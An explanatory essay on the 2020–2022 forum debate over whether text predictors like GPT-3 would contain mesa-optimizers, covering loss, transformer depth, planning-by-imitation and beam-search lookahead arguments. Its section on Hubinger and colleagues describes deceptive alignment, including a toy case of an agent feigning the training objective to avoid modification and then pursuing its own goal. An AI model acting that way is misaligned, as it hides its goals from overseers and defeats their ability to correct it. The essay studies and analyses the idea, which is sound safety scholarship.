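# Would pretrained language models contain mesa-optimizers? The arguments of 2020 to 2022

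## What a mesa-optimizer is and why GPT-3 raised the question

A mesa-optimizer is a trained machine-learning model that itself runs an optimization process, searching over possibilities for those that score well on an objective it represents internally. Evan Hubinger and four colleagues coined the term in 2019, mostly with reinforcement learning in mind, which trains a system by rewarding its actions. A year later, OpenAI presented GPT-3, a network that was trained only to predict the next word of a text but could learn new tasks from a few examples. Between July 2020 and November 2022, writers on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked websites for discussing AI safety, argued over whether such a predictor would come to contain an optimizer and whether that would be a reason to worry.

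Much of that argument turns on what the training rewards and on how much a network can compute before it has to answer.

### Next-token prediction

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As Phuong and Hutter (2022), in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*, set out, the probability of a whole text splits by the chain rule into a product of smaller predictions:

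P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

A model that gets every next-token probability right has learned the distribution of entire documents. Training scores each prediction with the cross-entropy loss, log(1/q), where q is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.

Suppose that in human writing the words "she poured the tea into the" are followed by "cup" half the time, "mug" a quarter of the time, and "pot" or "bowl" an eighth of the time each. A model with exactly those probabilities has a loss of log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit when the next word is "cup", 2 bits when it is "mug", and 3 bits when it is either of the others. Its average loss is 0.5·1 + 0.25·2 + 0.125·3 + 0.125·3 = 1.75 bits. No model can average less, because the writers' own choices are that uncertain. A cruder model that gives each of the four words a probability of a quarter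 has a loss of 2 bits every time. In general, in the terms of *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023), expected loss equals the entropy of the text plus an excess, and only the excess can be reduced. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the network's weights a little at a time to lower the loss, can therefore lower the cruder model's average loss by at most a quarter of a bit here.

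The loss depends only on the probabilities the model outputs, so a memorised phrase, a grammatical rule of thumb and an elaborate internal search all get the same loss if they produce the same probabilities.

Small differences in loss can also reflect large differences in ability. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay on GPT-3, Gwern Branwen compares a model that picks "he" or "she" at random after the name Janelle with one that always picks correctly. Their losses differ by less than 0.02 bits per character. Branwen concludes that a model has to reason to eliminate the last fractions of a bit. Branwen had never found this argument convincing in the abstract, but was persuaded by GPT-3's performance.

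### The forward pass and its fixed depth

GPT-3 is a transformer, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. Older networks carried a running state from one word to the next. The transformer has no recurrence and processes all positions in a text in parallel.

In a forward pass, one run from input to output, the network turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and adds another vector that encodes its position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention computes a query for every position and compares it with keys from that position and all earlier ones. The better a key matches, the more of the value vector from the key's position is taken in. A mask blocks later positions so that no prediction can use the tokens it is supposed to predict. A small feed-forward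 network then transforms each position's vector separately. After the top layer, the network converts the vector at each position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

Each layer takes its input only from the layer below. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so a chain of dependent steps within one pass can span at most 96 layers. A longer prompt adds computation within each layer but doesn't add layers, as *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) states formally.

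*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures depth in elementary operations instead of layers. For Google's Gemma 3 27B model, it gives an upper bound of 11,322 + 20·log₂T steps, where T is the number of tokens. "Fixed depth" is a slight simplification, but doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps to a bound of more than 11,000. In a recurrent network, the bound grows in proportion to the length of the text.

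This matters for planning because some problems seem to need long chains of steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that, under widely believed conjectures, shallow circuits cannot solve the general problem of planning in Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model of choosing actions under uncertainty. They infer that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning in a single pass.

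That limits long serial searches but leaves room for short ones. A forward pass can do many computations in parallel. Once it has scored fifty candidates, for example, it can pick the best in about six rounds of pairwise comparisons. A model that is writing text also gets a new pass for every token, with its earlier words as input, so it can continue a longer computation through what it writes.

### What counts as an optimizer

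*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimizer if it is "internally searching through a search space" of outputs, plans, strategies or the like for elements that score high on an objective function the system explicitly represents. Whether a system qualifies depends on the algorithm it runs, so good results alone are not enough. The paper gives the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle very well but optimizes nothing itself, since the person who designed it did the optimizing.

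Training a neural network involves one optimizer, gradient descent, which searches over possible weights. Hubinger and colleagues call this the base optimizer and its criterion the base objective. For a language model, the base objective is low cross-entropy loss. If the trained network also performs a search, it is a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" is their opposite of "meta", meaning one level down instead of up). The criterion its search uses to score candidates is the mesa-objective. Programmers don't write this objective; it is whatever happened to produce good performance in training. The term "mesa-optimizer" describes the algorithm that the network as a whole implements, not a smaller agent inside it.

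The main illustration in *Risks from Learned Optimization* is evolution, with natural selection as the base optimizer and the human brain as the mesa-optimizer. Natural selection favoured organisms that passed on their genes. Most organisms, such as plants, simply follow heuristics that selection built in, but humans have brains that consider options and pursue goals. Those goals are things like food and company, and hardly anyone aims to raise the frequency of their own alleles. The difference hardly mattered in the ancestral environment, but people today can decide not to have children, and by evolution's measure they then do very badly. The paper offers the analogy as an illustration and, up to a point, a proof that one optimizer can produce another with different goals, but warns that it probably won't hold up under close scrutiny.

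Inner alignment is the problem of making the mesa-objective match the base objective. Outer alignment is the problem of choosing a base objective that matches what the designers want.

In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger explained why it matters to look inside a model, even though its behaviour is much easier to observe. In his example, engineers train a model on small mazes that always have a green arrow at the exit, then test it on bigger mazes with the arrow somewhere in the middle. A model that had learned to reach the exit and one that had learned to reach the arrow would behave identically throughout training and differ only in the new mazes.

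A model with the wrong objective could remain competent in a new situation but use that competence for something nobody intended, which would be worse than if it stopped working. It might also perform well in training to keep its objective from being changed, then pursue that objective once it no longer risked modification. Hubinger and colleagues named this possibility deceptive alignment.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives a toy case in which an agent moves on a small grid for five rounds, two in training and three afterwards. The base objective is to reach corner A, but the agent's own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. If it goes to B in the first round, training rewrites its objective and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both training rounds, it keeps its objective and can reach B in all three later rounds. For the second strategy to work, the agent's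 objective has to cover what happens after its weights change, and the agent needs some model of what training selects for. It also has to expect the threat of modification to end. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish whether these conditions are possible from whether they are likely.

All this was speculation about future systems. The 2019 paper stated that existing systems did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers. Nearly three years later, in Astral Codex Ten's *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander still knew of no full example. His closest example was AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, but its programmers had written in the objective of winning by hand.

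### From agents to text predictors

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3 in May 2020. The model had 175 billion parameters (adjustable weights), ten times as many as any earlier non-sparse language model, and could take in 2,048 tokens at once. Brown and colleagues tested it without further training. They put a task description into the prompt, usually with between ten and a hundred worked examples, and let the model continue the text. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 got 64.3% right from an instruction alone, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several. It could also unscramble words, do three-digit arithmetic and use a made-up word in a sentence after a single definition.

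Branwen recalls in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that the GPT-3 paper went online on 28 May to "no fanfare" and much scoffing at the cost. People who worried about mesa-optimization had more reason to take notice.

Until then they had mostly thought about reinforcement learning, where planning has a clear benefit. The actions of an agent in a maze or a chess game change what happens next, so thinking ahead earns reward. Hubinger and colleagues allowed for other cases, and remarked in passing that predicting human behaviour might require something like human judgment, but they said reinforcement learning was their main focus.

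A text predictor seems unlikely to contain a planner. During pretraining, the next token comes from a stored document regardless of what the model predicted, so no prediction can make later text easier to predict. Brown and colleagues made a similar distinction in their list of limitations, where they suggested that useful language systems might be better thought of as taking "goal-directed actions rather than just making predictions".

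Yet GPT-3 improved at tasks while its weights stayed frozen, so the improvement had to come from computation in the forward passes. Brown and colleagues described this in-context learning as the inner loop of a two-level process, with training as the outer loop, although they left open whether the model learned new tasks or recognised old ones. The 2019 paper had described a similar arrangement, in which an outer process produces an inner one. GPT-3's loss had also fallen about as far as the trend from smaller models predicted, with no sign of levelling off, which suggested that larger models would keep improving. Forum writers began to ask about "GPT-N", a much larger successor trained in the same way. If mesa-optimizers could arise from text prediction alone, avoiding reinforcement learning would not prevent them.

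### Lookahead, search and goals

Many of the disagreements that followed came from people answering different questions under one name.

The weakest claim is that the model, while choosing the current token, also computes something about tokens several places ahead. For example, after "once upon", a network might represent "a time" as a single unit and produce both words from memory. This is a kind of lookahead, but the network hasn't compared any alternatives.

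The claim that the model runs a general search is much stronger. It means that the model uses the same procedure to generate candidates, evaluate them and keep the best, whether the task is a chess problem, a travel plan or the plot of a novel. Many cases fall in between. For example, a network might weigh two likely endings of a sentence in parallel, using machinery that works only on sentences, and it isn't obvious what to call that.

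A model could search without having a goal of its own. The route planner in a car searches, but it has no destination until the driver enters one. A language model could similarly search for a strong chess move when the text records a grandmaster's game and for a plausible blunder when it records a beginner's. Any search needs a criterion, so under the 2019 definition a network that searches has a mesa-objective in at least a weak sense. The fear was about an objective that stays the same from one text to the next and concerns the world beyond the text. Hubinger and colleagues assumed that a system that searches would have coherent objectives, but conceded in a footnote that search might be neither necessary nor sufficient for them.

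Lookahead in a language model is therefore only weak evidence of search, and even clear evidence of search would not settle whether the model has goals.

### The main posts, 2020 to 2022

LessWrong's index of posts on *mesa optimization* is long, and much of it has little to do with language models. These are the main posts in the argument over text predictors:

- July 2020: orthonormal, *Developmental Stages of GPTs*
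- 28 July 2020: Matthew Barnett, *What specific dangers arise when asking GPT-N to write an Alignment Forum post?*
- August 2020: Adam Scholl, *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning algorithms*
- August 2020: Abram Demski, *Mesa-Search vs Mesa-Control*
- September 2020: John Maxwell, *Why GPT wants to mesa-optimize & how we might change this*
- 11 April 2022: Scott Alexander, *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers*
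- August 2022: John Wentworth, *What's General-Purpose Search …?*, on why trained systems might contain it
- September 2022: janus, *Simulators*
- November 2022: Nicholas Kees and janus, *Searching for Search*

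## The argument that predicting people requires planning like them

People who plan wrote much of the text that GPT-3 learned from. A lawyer usually knows the conclusion of a brief before writing its first paragraph, and a crime novelist mentions a muddy boot in chapter two because of something that will happen in chapter twenty. Some forum writers concluded that a good enough predictor of text would have to plan as well. Laid out in steps, the argument is:

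1. Authors plan, so the words on a page depend partly on where the author means to end up.
2. A model that predicts those words very well must represent the planning behind them.
3. A network that has the machinery to represent planning can use the same machinery to plan.
4. A sufficiently good text predictor will therefore contain a planner.

Any pressure towards planning comes from the data, so the argument doesn't require the training itself to reward foresight. One participant in the forum discussions gave the example of a GPT-like model that learns to predict the moves of a chess program that plans by tree search (working through possible moves, the replies to them, and so on). The model isn't rewarded for winning, but every move it has to predict is the result of a plan.

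### The remark in the 2019 paper

The idea is older than GPT-3. Hubinger and colleagues included the presence of people in a list of task features that might make mesa-optimizers more likely. Humans often act as optimizers, they wrote, so reasoning about humans will probably involve reasoning about optimization, and a system that can do that is "likely also capable of reusing that same machinery to do optimization itself". They added that the task needn't mention people. If people generated the training data, a model of people may give a very good starting guess about what the data will look like. This closely describes the situation of language models, though the passage doesn't discuss them.

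The argument also conflates two ideas, as a participant in the forum discussion of the paper complained. The first is that a system might keep a model of people as a source of information and use its planning machinery to predict what they will do next. The second is that the learned algorithm might itself become a human-like reasoner with human-like goals, because that is a good way to match what humans produce. Someone suggested in reply that the second could happen in tasks close to something distinctly human, such as writing fiction or judging criminal cases, but called the argument speculative even by the standards of the paper.

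The difference affects how dangerous the network might be. A planner that works out what a character in a novel would do is a tool for prediction, while a network that has come to reason like a person might have motives of its own. The forum post *Thoughts on Human Models* gives reasons for caution about any design for general AI that relies on models of people, including attempts to imitate human thought or behaviour and attempts to learn human values. GPT-3 arguably qualifies because it learned to reproduce human writing, even though nobody set out to make it a model of people.

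Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* gives a reason to think that good prediction requires a model of the author. Branwen describes training as a series of gains that are easy at first and become harder. A model that guesses at random needs 8 bits per character. Learning how often letters and spaces occur brings this down to around 5, learning which words exist to 3 or 4, and learning which words tend to appear together to a little under 3. The model's sentences begin to make sense at about 2 bits, and Branwen uses an estimate of about 0.7 bits for people.

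The last part of the gap is whatever the simple patterns miss. Branwen's examples include an essay in which each word has to help build towards the conclusion and a scene in a novel where a dozen people at dinner scheme against one another. Knowing what one of the schemers wants and which lie she told earlier helps to predict what she will say next.

Branwen also listed ways this could fail in practice. The hard cases might be so rare that a model would need more text than exists to learn from them, or a network might keep learning facts and surface patterns but never anything deeper. GPT-3's performance was good evidence that larger networks acquire harder abilities, but only indirect evidence that representing people's plans would be one of them.

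### "Developmental Stages of GPTs"

In July 2020, orthonormal's post *Developmental Stages of GPTs* applied this kind of extrapolation to planning. GPT-3 had nearly the same design as GPT-2 but 117 times as many parameters, and the extra size brought in-context learning. The change looked to orthonormal like a move from one developmental stage to another. Planning might be a further stage, which a larger network of the same kind could reach without a new method.

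For safety purposes, orthonormal would not assume that such a network contained no internal optimizers. That position is easier to defend than a prediction that it would contain some. Nobody could reliably check, because, as Hubinger and colleagues had pointed out, researchers could see little of what goes on inside a network and had no general and precise definition of an optimizer. This uncertainty gives someone deciding whether to build GPT-N good reason to take the danger seriously, but it is not evidence that the network contains an optimizer.

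Daniel Kokotajlo went further in a comment on the post, saying that GPT-N would be misaligned "for mesa-optimizer reasons". For this to be true, GPT-N would have to contain a planner, and the planner's objective would also have to differ from what the designers wanted. What objective an inner optimizer in a text predictor would have is a separate question.

Branwen, also commenting there, argued that a model that pretends well enough to be an author who plans is, in effect, an author who plans. If GPT-N wrote crime novels in which a detail from chapter two, such as a boot, always turned out to matter in chapter twenty, a reader who called this only an imitation of plotting would have trouble saying what the imitation lacked.

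The discussion of arithmetic in *The Scaling Hypothesis* makes this easier to believe. A network can probably store tens of thousands of worked additions in the space it would need for a general method of adding, so memorising is easier at first. But text from the whole internet contains far too many sums to memorise. Branwen suggests that the simplest model that predicts them correctly will eventually be one that does arithmetic. Such a model would predict what a competent person will write after "4,817 + 2,956 =" by working out the answer.

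The argument is less clear-cut for planning than for addition. An addition problem has one right answer, so a model that reliably predicts the answers to new problems must compute them somehow. A novelist with a plan could write many different next sentences, and a model predicts well if it assigns a reasonable probability to the actual one. It can often do that with little information about the plan. For example, a model can assign a reasonable probability to muddy boots appearing in a crime novel, because they sometimes do, without identifying the murderer.

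"Amounts to" is also ambiguous, because Branwen's argument concerns what the model can produce, while the 2019 definition of an optimizer concerns the algorithm that produces it. Branwen's argument may be enough for someone worried about people acting on a plan that GPT-N has written, since a workable plan for a fraud is dangerous however it was produced. It does not settle whether the model has a hidden objective that could come out after training.

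### Free-writing and the hidden actor

ESRogs, another commenter on orthonormal's post, distinguished planning from fluent free-writing. A practiced writer can write without deciding in advance where the piece is going. Each sentence follows from the ones before it, and the result may read as if the writer had an outline. So a model could become extremely good at continuing text without planning where the text will go, and orthonormal conceded the distinction.

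The concession weakens the claim that good prediction requires a model of planning. Either process could produce a coherent page, so coherence alone doesn't show which one did. The commenters disputed what GPT-3's failed rhymes showed about planning, but they couldn't settle the matter from its output.

Free-writing works well when each step suggests the next, as in a chatty letter or a description of a walk, but badly when an early choice is right only because of a later one. In an acrostic, for instance, the first letters of the lines spell out a name, and a poet who ignores the name until the third line has probably already spoiled the poem. Human authors can also revise. The novelist may have added the muddy boot to chapter two in the fourth draft, once the ending was fixed. A model that generates text from left to right can't change what it has already written, so to write such a book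 well it would need some idea of the ending early on, or a good deal of luck.

Training, however, only tests how well a model predicts a novel, not how well it can write one. At every step of prediction, the model receives the author's actual preceding text, including any clues the author went back to insert, so it never has to make the ending work itself. A model could therefore become good at predicting planned books but remain mediocre at plotting, because its own early choices would not be connected to the ending as the author's were.

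Aaro Salosensaari objected to the word "pretend". Saying that GPT pretends to be an author suggests that it has a self separate from that author, just as an actor playing Hamlet has a life offstage and may have reasons for taking the part. But a text predictor might have no separate self and simply map the text so far to probabilities for the next token. To describe GPT as pretending is therefore to assume a hidden self, when the question was whether one exists.

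This weakens the deceptive alignment version of the argument more than it weakens Branwen's. Branwen needed only to claim that a good enough performance of planning has the effects of planning, and that claim doesn't need the word "pretend". Deceptive alignment also requires something behind the performance that has its own objective. Even a perfect imitation of a planning author gives no independent reason to believe that such a thing exists.

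### Krueger's argument from difficulty

David Krueger gave a reason for the same conclusion that doesn't depend on who wrote the text. In the same month, Matthew Barnett had asked on the Alignment Forum what would go wrong if people asked GPT-N to write a post on AI safety. Krueger thought the most obvious risk was that GPT-N would be running, among other things, a superintelligent optimization process that understood its own situation. He didn't think this was very likely for the next few models, or possibly ever, because the training was supervised and rewarded only the immediate prediction.

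Barnett asked what such a process might plausibly be aiming at. Krueger had no answer and didn't think the aim mattered much compared with the kind of computation involved. In its simplest form, he explained, the argument is that language is so hard to handle without agent-like computation that anyone who sees GPT-N succeed should assume it does such computation inside. The network would have arrived at something agent-like by chance during training because nothing else worked well enough.

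The conclusion depends on how hard it is for a system that isn't agent-like to master language, and in 2020 nobody had a good estimate of that. Suppose that, before training, there is a 5% chance that gradient descent will find an agent-like way of mastering language and a 1% chance that it will find some other way. If the model then masters language, the odds are five to one that it did so in the agent-like way. If the chance of finding another way was instead 20%, the odds are four to one against. The strength of the evidence also depends on what the model can do. Writing fluent product reviews is much weaker evidence that a model is agent-like than writing original research, since there may be many ways of doing the easier task.

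Krueger himself called the argument "fully general", since it applies whenever a relatively weak learning algorithm is used on a relatively hard task, and he didn't think the choice of task or algorithm made much difference. He also said it was very unclear how much weight to give the argument, either in general or in a particular case. That caution seems right, because the details of any one task can't lend much support to an argument that applies equally to text prediction, protein folding and Go.

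Go and chess show how hard it is to use such an argument even after a network has succeeded at the task. Hubinger and colleagues similarly claimed that a network with no built-in search that learned to play chess well would plausibly have to do something like a tree search internally, given reasonable limits on computing power. A year later *The Scaling Hypothesis* cited AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, as having reached professional-level play even when its network chose moves without the tree search that its programmers had supplied. That result is consistent with the network having learned to search internally, as the argument from difficulty implies, but also with professional-level play taking less search than people supposed.

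### Three ways to predict a chess move

Both arguments depend on the inference that a network that predicts planners also plans. Chess is a good test of this inference because chess players plan and a language model's training text contains many game records.

In a printed chess game that begins with the Ruy Lopez, a standard opening, Black's most common reply is to attack White's bishop with a pawn. A model that has to predict the next move can learn this from frequency alone, without repeating the work that generations of players did to understand why the reply is good.

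Later in the game frequency helps less, because the position may never have occurred before. The network might still have information about the player, such as that she swaps queens whenever she is ahead, or that she is a beginner who seldom notices a threat from across the board. It can represent "she is winning and wants to simplify" and give a higher probability to exchanges. It then represents a planner's aim, and in that sense models her planning, but it hasn't compared any moves. It could also represent that she is a brilliant attacker and raise the probability that she makes a surprising sacrifice, without being able to find the sacrifice itself.

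In a sharp enough position, knowing the player's habits isn't enough to predict her move either. The model has to do some of what she did, considering candidate moves and the replies to them and judging which move leaves her best placed, so in this case modelling the planner is close to planning.

Suppose that patterns and habits narrow the choice to eight moves and give no way to decide between them. The model's loss is then log₂8 = 3 bits. A search would identify the best of the eight. If the player is a grandmaster who finds the best move 80% of the time, and otherwise picks evenly among the other seven, a model that searches can bring its average loss down to

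0.8 · log₂(1/0.8) + 0.2 · log₂(7/0.2) ≈ 1.28 bits.

The search saves about 1.7 bits. For a beginner who finds the best move only 20% of the time, the same calculation gives 2.97 bits, so the search saves only 0.03. To do better, the model would have to reproduce beginners' mistakes, and a list of typical blunders might do that as well as a search.

The pressure to search is therefore real, but it is strong only where the author searched well and simpler clues no longer help. Its effect on training also depends on how often such cases arise. If one token in a million is a move like the grandmaster's, the search lowers the model's average loss by less than two millionths of a bit per token. This is Branwen's worry about rare signals again, and it is a reason to expect planning machinery later in training and in larger models, if at all. The argument would be stronger if one planning method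 worked for chess, courtroom strategy and dinner-party intrigue, because the small gains from each would then add up to favor the same method.

A model that did search for the grandmaster's move would meet much of the 2019 definition, since it would compare candidate moves by an objective that it represents, at least while processing that game. It is less clear whether this would make the whole network a mesa-optimizer. In the forum discussion of the 2019 paper, a reader objected that a system which uses optimization machinery to predict other agents contains an optimizer but isn't one itself, because something else in the system decides when to use the machinery and what for. The reply was that the network would have learned both the machinery and whatever controls it, and could use its optimization for prediction for other purposes too, "or vice versa".

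The chess search looks for moves that would win the game for the grandmaster, and the rest of the network uses the result to help predict the next token. The network would have to change further to use the same search for its own purposes. Gradient descent would favour that change only if it lowered the loss, that is, only if planning for its own purposes made the network better at predicting text.

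## The argument that looking ahead improves next-word prediction

In September 2020, John Maxwell argued that a language model could predict the next word better if it first looked ahead by trying out several continuations internally, and that gradient descent would therefore tend to build the machinery for doing so. His post, *Why GPT wants to mesa-optimize & how we might change this*, grew out of the discussion of orthonormal's post two months earlier. His model for that machinery was beam search, an algorithm that programmers run on top of a language model to generate text.

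### How beam search works

A language model gives only probabilities for the next token, so a program that generates text needs a rule for choosing one. The simplest rule, greedy selection, always takes the most probable token. This can produce poor text, because the most probable token may have no good continuation.

Beam search keeps several partial texts going at once. It scores each one by multiplying together the probabilities of its tokens. The number of texts it keeps is the beam width, k:

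1. Start a partial text with each of the k most probable next tokens.
2. Extend every partial text by every possible token, and multiply its score by that token's probability.
3. Keep the k extended texts with the highest scores and discard the rest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the texts are long enough, then return the best.

Suppose a text begins "She opened the", and the model gives "door" 50%, "letter" 30% and "window" 20%. With a beam width of two, the search keeps "door" and "letter". After "door", the most likely words are "and" (30%) and "slowly" (20%), so the pairs score 0.15 and 0.10. After "letter", they are "from" (70%) and "and" (20%), so the pairs score 0.21 and 0.06. The search keeps "letter from" and "door and". Greedy selection would have chosen "door" and missed the most probable pair.

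Discarding candidates makes this search computationally feasible. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible five-token continuations, but a beam search of width ten scores only half a million candidates at each step. However, it can discard the beginning of a text that would have turned out best.

### Orange and marigold

Maxwell's example is a rhyming poem about cheeses. Its first two lines rhyme "white" with "night", and the third begins "Cheddar is". A decent model will probably predict "orange" next, but almost nothing rhymes with it. In Maxwell's imagined training text, the cheddar is "marigold", and the following line ends with "too old".

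He compared an ordinary model, "naive GPT", with one he called "beam search amplified". The amplified model runs a beam search using the naive model's probabilities and notes which words the best completions start with. It then averages that distribution with the naive model's own. Here is the calculation with invented numbers, for a search that returns ten completions and an average that weights both sides equally:

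| Next word | Naive model | First words of the ten completions | Amplified model |
|---|---|---|---|
| orange | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| yellow | 20% | 30% | 25% |
| marigold | 2% | 60% | 31% |
| anything else | 28% | 0% | 14% |

"Marigold" is an unlikely word on its own, so the beam has to be wide enough to keep it at the first pruning step. If it is kept, it scores well because the model can find many good ways to finish the couplet from there.

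When the next word is "marigold", the naive model has a loss of log₂(1/0.02) ≈ 5.64 bits and the amplified model has a loss of log₂(1/0.31) ≈ 1.69 bits. When the next word is "orange", the amplified model does worse, with a loss of 1.74 bits against the naive model's 1 bit. If those were the only two outcomes, the amplified model would have a lower average loss as long as poets in this position chose "marigold" more than about 16% of the time.

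The amplified model plays no part in training. Gradient descent only adjusts the naive model's weights so that "marigold" becomes more probable. Maxwell inferred that this pushes the weights towards the kind of computation that would make the amplified model's predictions. The connection is loose, because anything that raises the probability of "marigold" lowers the loss, including memorizing this poem. Maxwell acknowledged that it was unclear how often such situations arise, and that learning which words are easy to rhyme might usually be the easier solution.

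He also suggested building the amplified model to test whether it gives real text a higher probability. He preferred GPT-2 for this, in case GPT-3 was already looking ahead. A positive result would show that lookahead could improve prediction, though gradient descent might still not find it.

Several commenters pointed out that training involves no sampling. If a model in training predicts "orange" and the actual word is "marigold", it is penalized once, and its next prediction is based on the text up to and including "marigold". The dead end after "orange" therefore matters only when a model generates text. Training can reward lookahead only through better predictions.

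However, attention lets later positions in the text use the vectors that the network computed at earlier ones. A network could therefore compute something about rhymes at "Cheddar is" that helps it predict the end of the next line, and training would reward that even if it did not help it predict the current word.

### Whether a transformer could do it, and the danger if it did

Maxwell thought beam search would be unusually easy for a transformer to learn. Methods such as gradient descent and simulated annealing improve one solution over many steps, but a forward pass allows only a limited number. Beam search needs far fewer, though that limit would still restrict how far ahead it could look. He also thought the way a transformer works "sounds like beam search", because an attention step finds the earlier data that scores highly on some criterion, and the network then computes something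 from it and passes the result on.

Attention only partly resembles beam search, because it selects among positions in the existing text rather than among possible words not yet written. To do beam search, the network would have to represent the candidates and their scores in its vectors, and separately learn how to extend them.

In *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?*, Steven Byrnes gave a reason to expect such emulation to be inefficient. He guessed that a generic recurrent network that learned to imitate AlphaZero's tree search might run it a million times less efficiently than DeepMind's own code. Byrnes had very low confidence in the post as a whole, and a narrow beam is much simpler than AlphaZero's search. Still, any capacity the network uses for an inefficient search is unavailable for learning more about text.

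Maxwell worried that a model might reuse planning it had learned for prediction. Suppose the training data includes chess problems that ask for a win by Black in six turns against the best play by White. A model with internal lookahead could predict the solutions by searching for game records in which White plays well and Black still wins. This search would be a form of planning that arose only because it helps predict the printed answers. The network might then use the same ability for other things, such as searching for an idea that scores highly on some attribute that happens to correlate with harm.

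In the discussion, Maxwell said he expected one general mechanism instead of many small ones because a general one takes fewer parameters. Orthonormal had noted that GPT-3 could maintain a plot but couldn't plan its way to a satisfying ending, and would have been somewhat surprised if GPT-4 had the same problem. Maxwell suspected that GPT-4 would either still fail at endings or have some internal lookahead that it could use across many kinds of writing, but he didn't know which was more likely. These alternatives leave out the possibility that a model could get better at endings by learning a great deal about how stories end. And a network that searched for a grandmaster's chess move would have to change further before it used that search for anything but prediction.

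### Krueger's reply: there is nothing left to gain

David Krueger objected, though he admitted he had not yet read the post. GPT-3 is trained only to predict the probability of the next token given the preceding ones. Krueger wrote that if a model already has that probability right, beam search can't improve it, because of conservation of expected evidence. This is the principle that you can't expect, on average, to change your mind in a particular direction.

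To see why, let x be the text so far, w a candidate for the next word and y a possible continuation after w. The probability of w is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that start with it:

P(w | x) = Σ P(w, y | x) = P(w | x) · Σ P(y | x, w) = P(w | x) · 1

where each sum runs over every continuation y of some fixed length. The last sum is 1 because some continuation must follow. Looking ahead over every possible future and adding up the results therefore returns the probability the model started with.

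Suppose that the right probability for "marigold" is 30%. If the poet writes it, the next line ends in "old" 90% of the time, and otherwise only 5% of the time. A reader who could see the next line would raise the probability of "marigold" to about 89% if the line ended in "old", and lower it to about 4% if it didn't. The next line ends in "old" 30.5% of the time, so the weighted average of these two probabilities is 0.305 · 0.885 + 0.695 · 0.043 ≈ 0.30, the same as before. Seeing the next line would be very useful, but a model can only imagine it, and an imagined line adds no information about what the poet wrote.

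Krueger then qualified his point. He wrote that a transformer has to estimate the right probability efficiently in a single forward pass, and that this "might involve approximations to beam search sometimes". Maxwell replied that his own post explored this possibility. When nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger who wrote often about GPT models, raised Krueger's argument again, Maxwell answered that nothing would improve a perfect predictor. He was talking about what training might build while the predictor was still imperfect, and any real model is imperfect both during and after training.

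This answer is correct but incomplete. The derivation is a bigger problem for Maxwell than the exchange suggests, because the equation holds for any model's probabilities, including wrong ones. If the naive model gives "marigold" 2%, then adding up the probabilities it gives to all continuations that start with that word will also give 2%. Beam search gives a different answer only because it keeps the few most probable completions instead of adding them all up, which favours words after which the text is easy to predict.

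This bias towards words with predictable continuations helps in a rhyming poem, since a poet might choose a word that leads to an obvious rhyme, but it can make predictions worse elsewhere. Suppose a biography reads "She was born in the", and the right probabilities for the next word are 20% for "village" and 10% for "United". A search for the most probable completions will favour "United", even though "village" is twice as likely. This is because "States" almost certainly follows "United", while thousands of different names could follow "village".

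Lookahead helps reliably only if it adds information that the initial prediction left out. In the poem, that could be that the next line will rhyme. Suppose the network starts from the naive probabilities and multiplies each by the chance that a rhyming line can follow: 1% for "orange", 10% for "yellow", 50% for "marigold" and 5% for everything else. The products are 0.005, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.014. Rescaling them to add up to one gives "marigold" a probability of about 20% and "orange" about 10%.

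A network could get this large improvement by working out lines that might follow each word. But it could also get the same result without lookahead, by storing a single number for each word that records how easily the word rhymes.

Nostalgebraist made a related objection to Maxwell's picture, in which a lookahead procedure corrects a good predictor that has neglected the future. Nostalgebraist saw no reason for a real network's computation to divide into these two parts, given that the benefits were small and an internal beam search would take a lot of parameters. Another commenter asked why lookahead should emerge just because it would improve performance, since gradient descent misses many possible improvements. Maxwell replied that whether training found lookahead would probably depend on complicated details, and that hoping it wouldn't was not a robust safety plan. The commenter agreed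 but still wanted to know how likely training was to find it.

### Nostalgebraist's reply: text is like the weather

Nostalgebraist doubted that lookahead would help much, even if a model could do it without using any extra resources. In this view, language modelling is like weather forecasting, in that even the best possible predictions get worse quickly with each further step. A predictor that is extremely good at short range will therefore do little better than chance at a few times that range.

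Chaos makes the weather hard to predict far ahead, but nostalgebraist gave two other reasons why text is. People write to tell readers something they couldn't have worked out for themselves, and if the last few pages were predictable from the rest, the writer would have had no reason to write them. The model also isn't told who is writing or for whom, and it would need that information even if it could predict exactly what any given person would say next.

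The errors build up quickly, as a rough calculation shows. If a model gives each actual token a probability of 1/4, it gives the next ten together a probability of (1/4)¹⁰, or about one in a million, so a beam of a hundred candidate continuations will almost never contain what the author wrote.

Nostalgebraist also disputed that "orange" was a mistake, arguing that it would be the right guess if the author wanted to illustrate Maxwell's point about rhyme. In Maxwell's post, an ellipsis followed "Cheddar is".

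Maxwell asked whether a byline would show the model who was writing. Nostalgebraist answered by starting a passage in the comment with the title of Maxwell's post and Maxwell's name, to show that a byline is only more text and doesn't guarantee who the author is. An author line that reads "Julius Caesar" might refer to the Roman or to someone on the internet who uses the name. Maxwell replied that his name in the byline still makes it far more likely that he is the author. If people can tell a real byline from one written to make a point, a language model could in principle do so too.

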